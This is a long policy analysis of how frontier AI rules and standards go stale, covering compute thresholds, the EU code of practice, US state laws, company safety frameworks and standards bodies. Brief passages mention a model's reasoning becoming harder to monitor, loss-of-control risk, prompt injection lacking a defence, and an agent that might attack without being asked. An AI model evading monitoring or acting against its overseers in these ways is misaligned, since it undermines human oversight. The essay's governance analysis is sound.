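Legislators used the amount of computation that went into training to decide which models to cover. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. US state laws use 10^26. Legislators treated computation as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

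A common estimate multiplies the number of weights a model uses by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet, as Pistillo notes, the model reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks, even though both had probably exceeded the EU's threshold.

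Better algorithms are one reason. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued in the 28 months since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a capability that took 10^25 operations then now takes about 9 × 10^23, or about one-eleventh as many. At the slower and faster ends of the range, the computation needed has fallen by a factor of four or almost 50.

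Reasoning models also weaken the link between training computation and capability, because they improve by doing more computation at run time. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that developers could sometimes save about nine-tenths of the training computation by using ten to a hundred times as much computation at run time. The thresholds count only training computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5, a reasoning model, took less computation to train than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5.

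In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. In January 2025, DeepSeek improved six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. California's definition counts a model's own training and later modifications, but not the training of the larger model it was distilled from. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

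All three techniques let capable models stay under the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets push more models over it, including many no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26. If a law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

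*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter, which regulators should follow with tests of what a model can do. The EU's rules come fairly close to this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. California's definition has no similar exceptions, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however dangerous it is.

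The EU can also update its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission may change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only legislators can make them.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act leaves the details for developers of general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and contains all four styles of drafting:

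| Style | What developers agree to do | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, name the people responsible, and report serious incidents | Well |
| Outcome-based | Set levels of risk, usually in terms of capabilities they can measure, and keep the risk acceptable | The levels still make sense, but tests for them wear out quickly |
| Assurance-argument-based | Explain in a report on each model why its risks are acceptable, and when that would stop being true | Well, if developers keep the reports up to date |
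| Prescriptive | Take listed security measures, such as strong encryption of stored models, or equally effective ones | Still usable, but most likely to date |

Most of the code's commitments would still apply to an agent or a reasoning model. Under the code, developers should update a model's report when they have reason to think the report's argument no longer holds, such as when the model has gained new tools or more computation at run time. The code therefore covers a change that the Act's compute threshold misses.

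Two parts of the code have aged less well. The first is the timing of the full report. Developers agree to assess risks throughout development, but they owe the report only when they put a model on the EU market. The August events at OpenAI showed how much of the danger can come earlier, while a company is still training and testing a model. The second is the list of possible safeguards, which includes making a model's written reasoning more transparent. That safeguard was promising in 2025, but OpenAI has since found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The listed safeguards are only examples, so a developer can switch to another without waiting for a new code.

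The code's list of risks has held up better than OpenAI's. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies can't remove risks from this list as they can from their own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law. Its contents page includes harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risk that the company had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.

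Unlike a harmonised standard, the code brings no presumption of compliance. The Commission still hadn't requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. If it had requested them that month, and the first had taken as long to gain legal effect as the EU's first standard for high-risk AI, developers could have relied on it from about March 2030.

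### State laws built on company frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

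New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and start in January 2027. New York sets a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

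California's legislators avoided naming tests or safeguards that could become outdated. Instead, each developer must write a framework describing its own thresholds and tests, and how it takes account of national and international standards, most of which don't exist yet for frontier models. Developers must review their framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

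This makes the company, rather than the legislature, responsible for keeping the rules current. For example, a developer might promise to test each new model for four weeks, then start building agents that can work unsupervised for a month. It could change its tests the same day, while a legislature might need a year to amend a law. But it could also cut testing to one week because a competitor is about to release a better model. If it published that reason and followed the new rule, it would probably still comply with the law.

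Developers generally accept that their frameworks have to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found an update policy in 12 company frameworks, but conditions for halting development in only eight. Pistillo reports criticism that the early frameworks had no clear mechanism for regular updates, so some of these policies may be little more than promises to review the framework.

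The laws also give companies a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of legally binding documents. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy, and it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under both the policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If California can enforce only the compliance documents, a company can weaken its better-known policy without justifying the change to the state.

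Keeping a framework current also takes staff, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has enough. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The three laws apply the same way whoever is right, because they regulate the published framework and whether the company follows it.

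Illinois's auditors may be able to look more closely, but if they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve tests that stopped being useful months earlier.

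## Proposals for drafting frontier AI standards

Proposals for frontier AI standards differ on how detailed the standards should be, who should write them and how often they should be revised. If auditors check developers only against the developers' own rules, someone else has to notice when those rules go stale.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic law to explain the difference between rules and principles. A rule might set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, while a principle might tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance whether they are within the limit, and a camera can catch those who aren't, but 70 is too fast in fog. The principle covers fog, but a police officer has to judge each case.

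Most laws fall somewhere between broad principles and specific rules, and some requirements in a law can be more specific than others. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues advise lawmakers to start mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and to add rules as good practices emerge. In the meantime, regulators would monitor developers closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and urgently hire people who can judge a safety case.

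Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what would reduce it?
- How much do companies need legal certainty?
- Do companies' interests match the public's?

Four more questions help decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should write the details. They ask who has the expertise, who can update the text most easily, whose interests match the public's, and whether anyone can oversee the people doing the writing. Schuett and colleagues apply both sets to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. Their answers for three of them are very different:

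| Practice | Main considerations | Detail | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Experts disagree about thresholds and safeguards, and most of the expertise is inside companies | Low | Developers, under a regulator's supervision |
| Reporting information about models | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it | High | Regulators |
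| Protecting models from theft | Attacks specific to AI are uncertain, but national security experts know a lot about spies | Medium | Regulators and standards bodies, with those experts' help |

The advice on safety frameworks has held up well. If a legislature had copied the tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, those tests would have been out of date within about a year. Specific reporting rules have so far lasted better than tests. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident applies to an agent as easily as to a chatbot, although the law is less than a year old.

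It is less certain that rules will become more specific as regulators gain experience. US nuclear regulators, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. They changed approach because the requirements were burdensome and hadn't prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. The UK's Ministry of Defence also replaced prescriptive requirements with a broader duty.

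### Do the seven assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, and accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of them are wrong.

| Assumption in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Holds |
| Many safety practices are new | Holds for testing, less so for reporting |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Holds in part, because outside testers now contribute more |
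| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators have little expertise or information | Weaker for expertise, still true for information |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Mostly untested |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest |

Testing is still immature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a notice of a first public draft, released on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in place of "AI". Developers have based decisions on tests of dangerous capabilities since 2023, so this advice will arrive more than three years after they first needed it.

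Governments have gained some expertise. The UK AI Security Institute builds its own simulated networks, and Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive test data. Information is harder to get than expertise, and METR's access to Anthropic's internal evidence is still unusual.

The most important assumption is that regulators can judge what developers do, because the whole approach depends on it. Judging a safety case is probably easier than writing detailed rules, but regulators may still struggle to do it well. METR's specialists gave only a best guess about the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models, and some US meat inspectors expected to need years just to review plants' safety plans.

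The state laws so far leave the details to developers, as Schuett and colleagues advised, but without the close supervision they also recommended. Without that supervision, their assumption about incentives is a reason to leave less to developers, who have often weakened their own frameworks. Stricter rules wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a company that interprets a principle in its own favour may also look for loopholes in a rule.

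### Slow bodies and fast bodies

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) propose dividing standards work by how settled each issue is. Formal bodies such as ISO and IEC would standardise well-understood "trailing-edge" issues, while faster organisations would write technical specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test a model for bias, and an industry consortium could supply the current test.

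Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. They chose people with different interests, including members of standards committees, people from competing organisations, and users of standards in government and industry. This was sensible, because committee members tend to favour their own organisations. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". But fairness is unusually political, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that their findings apply to every area of AI.

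Interviewees thought formal standards bodies had strong reputations and sound procedures but were too slow for new problems. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Efforts to include more people had sometimes made this worse, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Interviewees also doubted certificates for individual models, because developers keep changing the models and a certificate could lose its value soon after it was issued.

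Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing the formal bodies altogether, as the IETF largely did for the internet, because AI developers lack the incentive that made internet companies cooperate. A computer maker that ignores the internet's protocols can't exchange data with anyone, but a developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model. Formal bodies give companies a reason to comply through their links to governments and certification schemes.

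Other work supports the division. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It concludes that the international standards are more systematic, but often abstract and too slow to change, and recommends combining them with the companies' newer methods. A reader replying to the online essay *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* argued that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and rarely change what the leaders do.

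The main objections concern legitimacy and capture, which are already problems in formal bodies. According to the interviewees, some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

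Faster bodies could be even easier for industry to capture because they work more closely with AI developers. Interviewees said that companies such as OpenAI were largely absent from formal committees and preferred these newer organisations. Under the proposal, developers would therefore have the most influence over the newest problems, which outsiders understand least.

Government institutes could provide a counterweight. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that they coordinate several ways of developing standards and keep the results consistent. But governments can also be secretive. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US government was negotiating standards for releasing advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information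 on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued to obtain them.

It can also be hard to tell which issues are settled. For example, a European standard covers prompt injection, but there is no reliable defence against it, so a formal body can standardise the duty to test for it but not the solution.

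### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the formal standards bodies by giving their committees a nearly complete text to start from. In its Zero Drafts project, NIST collects suggestions from the public, writes a draft and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The project also lets people comment without joining a committee.

| Date | Progress on the draft about documentation |
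|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST announces the project |
| September 2025 | NIST publishes an outline |
| July 2026 | NIST publishes the first public draft |
| 16 September 2026 | Comments close |
| Still to come | A final version, a proposal to SC 42 through the US national committee, and the usual ISO and IEC process |

NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (September 2025), took six months, and the first draft took another ten. If NIST submitted a final version in January 2027 and SC 42 then needed the usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would appear between July 2028 and January 2030, more than three and possibly almost five years after the project began. A good first draft might shorten the committee stage, but members would still have to agree on the text, which takes most of the time at the IETF.

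NIST chose two subjects with an established body of research, documentation and testing. The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, because practices for documenting those are less mature. It therefore leaves out filters that check a model's answers and the tools an agent can use. NIST has also released an outline of its testing document, which will provide a general framework without specific methods. Both documents are on the trailing edge, where Roberts and Ziosi think formal bodies should work.

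NIST doesn't expect to maintain the documentation standard after submitting it. If the standard goes stale, SC 42 will have to revise it through its normal process, so the project speeds up only the first edition.

### Industry bodies and insurers

Several leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety. Within two years it had published technical reports, and Roberts and Ziosi say documents from bodies like it often work much like standards. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has produced safety benchmarks. Both are quicker than ISO, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the growing number of such documents overwhelms the companies meant to choose among them.

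Insurers have a different reason to write standards, since they pay when something goes wrong. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, because electrical equipment was causing fires. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents UL as a model for AI. In 1995, UL investigated devices that cut the power when they detect a dangerous electrical arc. It issued a standard for them in late 1996, and the US electrical code required them from 1999. Schuett and colleagues hope for this sequence, in which a practice is shown to work and then becomes a rule. The process took only four years, but household wiring changes much more slowly than AI.

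Trout and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone who writes AI standards. Either the drafters revise specific requirements as quickly as the technology changes, or they use phrases such as "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance. The comparison below, based on their work, shows what four existing standards ask a company to do about an agent's hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods:

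| Standard | First released | Revised | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Probably every five years | Define and document ways to check the system |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Every few years | Recommended safeguards, in a separate profile |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | Unknown | A general check for invalid outputs |
| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | 2025 | Every quarter | Named safeguards, such as showing sources, and a pass in an outside test |

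Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and concede that their standard is more burdensome and keeps changing.

In the simple model of staleness, quarterly revision would keep a standard up to date much more of the time. If a committee takes three months to draft each edition and publishes every three months, the edition in force accounts for every major change 69% of the time in a field that has one such change a year, compared with 1% for the slowest committee considered earlier. If major changes arrive every three months, the figure falls from 69% to 23%.

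AIUC-1 covers companies that deploy agents and has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues think the largest risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control, would need special arrangements, including government support. Insurers also care mainly about harm that somebody can claim for. Their standards may therefore work well for risks such as an agent giving customers wrong refunds, but they are a weak basis for rules on dangerous capabilities.

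The dilemma is less severe for a whole standard than for a single requirement, because a standard can combine a lasting duty with a test that the committee can replace.

### One duty in four styles

Suppose a standards body wants developers to assess whether a model could help carry out cyberattacks. It could write the duty in any of these (invented) ways:

- **Prescriptive:** Before release, the developer shall run the model on the 40 hacking tasks in Annex A, without tools and with at most 2,000 words of reasoning per task, and shall report the score.
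- **Outcome-based:** The developer shall show that the model takes over the reference network in fewer than 1% of attempts, even when testers do all they can to help it succeed.
- **Process-based:** Before release and after every significant change, the developer shall identify how the model could contribute to a cyberattack, test it for the abilities involved, and record the results and the reviewer's name.
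- **Assurance-argument-based:** The developer shall present an argument, with evidence and a list of assumptions, that the risk of the model contributing to a serious cyberattack is acceptably low.

The developer then lets the model reason for a hundred times as long before it answers, and customers begin to use it as an agent that can run commands. Finally, a new model solves all 40 tasks and takes over the reference network every time.

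| Draft | Longer reasoning | Agents | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The word limit hides the new ability. The standards body must change the annex. | The ban on tools hides the new ability. The standards body must change the annex. | Every strong model scores 40. The standards body must replace the tasks. |
| Outcome-based | The text still works, but old results don't count. The developer must test again. | The test doesn't show whether an agent would attack without being asked. The standards body must add a limit for that. | Every strong model fails. The standards body must decide whether the network is still realistic. |
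| Process-based | The text works if the developer treats the new setting as a significant change. The developer must reassess. | The text still works. The developer must add new risks and tests. | The developer can keep recording useless scores. It must find a harder test, and an auditor must insist on one. |
| Assurance-argument-based | An assumption about reasoning fails. The developer must rewrite its case. | An assumption about tools fails. The developer must rewrite its case. | The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm. It must show that its safeguards work. |

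The standards body has to repair the prescriptive draft three times and the outcome-based draft twice. It never has to repair the other two drafts, but under those, every developer has to repair its own work. Twenty developers would make 60 repairs in total, and a competent person has to check each one. Some developers will probably miss a change that a good committee would have caught.

The drafts also differ in how noticeable their failures are. After the first two changes, a developer can follow the prescriptive draft and report a reassuringly low score, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. When a model fails the outcome-based test, its developer can't comply and will quickly ask the standards body to review the test. A standards body that can't watch the field closely should prefer requirements whose failures are this noticeable.

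Better wording would have prevented some of these problems. If the prescriptive draft had required the longest reasoning setting available to customers, it would still have worked after the first change. But its drafters would have had to foresee that developers would sell reasoning time.

A combination would work better than any of the four proposals alone. The process-based duty sets when developers must reassess, and the safety argument requires them to draw a conclusion from what they find. If the standards body chooses the test, developers can't pick an easy one, as long as somebody replaces the test before it goes stale.

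### Expiry dates, review triggers and replaceable annexes

An **expiry date** makes somebody reconsider a requirement even if nobody has noticed a problem. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted little more than a year, so twelve months would be a reasonable expiry period for a test of frontier models.

If the duty to test expires on that date, developers have fewer obligations whenever the committee is late, and they gain from delaying it. It is safer to keep the duty and let only the test's status expire. A good score on the old test would then no longer be enough to show compliance, and developers would have to offer other evidence. This would be expensive for small companies, which may not have staff who can design a test. A committee could also renew the old test every year without reviewing it.

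A **review trigger** starts a review after a specific event, such as a model scoring above 80% on the test, a serious incident or the first public demonstration of a new kind of attack. A trigger might give little warning. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a trigger based on the first takeover of the small network would have given at most 35 weeks' notice before models beat the hardest network. That is less than the 38 weeks of votes and comments on ISO and IEC's full route.

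Triggers work only if somebody has foreseen the change and someone is watching for it. People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been met, especially if a company decides for itself, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. An outside body should therefore decide, and it needs access to developers' unpublished results.

A **replaceable annex** keeps a standard's tests and lists of techniques separate from its main duties. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar layout, but the committee can change it only through the full procedure for revising the standard. The documentation draft by Amironesei and Dunietz is more flexible because other groups can extend its basic templates through separate profiles. Someone could write a profile for a new kind of model without revising the templates.

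Frequent changes to a standard make it harder to know which version applies. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose that each AI system carry a machine-readable record with a version number, so that a buyer's software can check it. The record for a distilled model would link to the record for the larger model it was trained to imitate. They also warn that established companies can capture such standards by tying them to their own tools, or by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

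Even an annex with an attentive owner can be slow to update. NIST puts the year in the number of its catalogue of attacks on AI, so old editions are easy to spot. In November 2026, it released a draft of the next edition, focused on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). The draft came 20 months after the previous edition and more than a year after agents came into wide use, even though the catalogue sets no requirements that companies could object to.

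Laws can cancel out the benefit of updating an annex quickly. The EU's first standard for high-risk AI took three months to be cited in the Official Journal. If each new version of a quarterly test took as long, it would gain legal effect at about the time the next one came out. Legislators could avoid this by referring to the latest version instead of a dated one, but the annex's owner could then change companies' legal duties without consulting any elected official.
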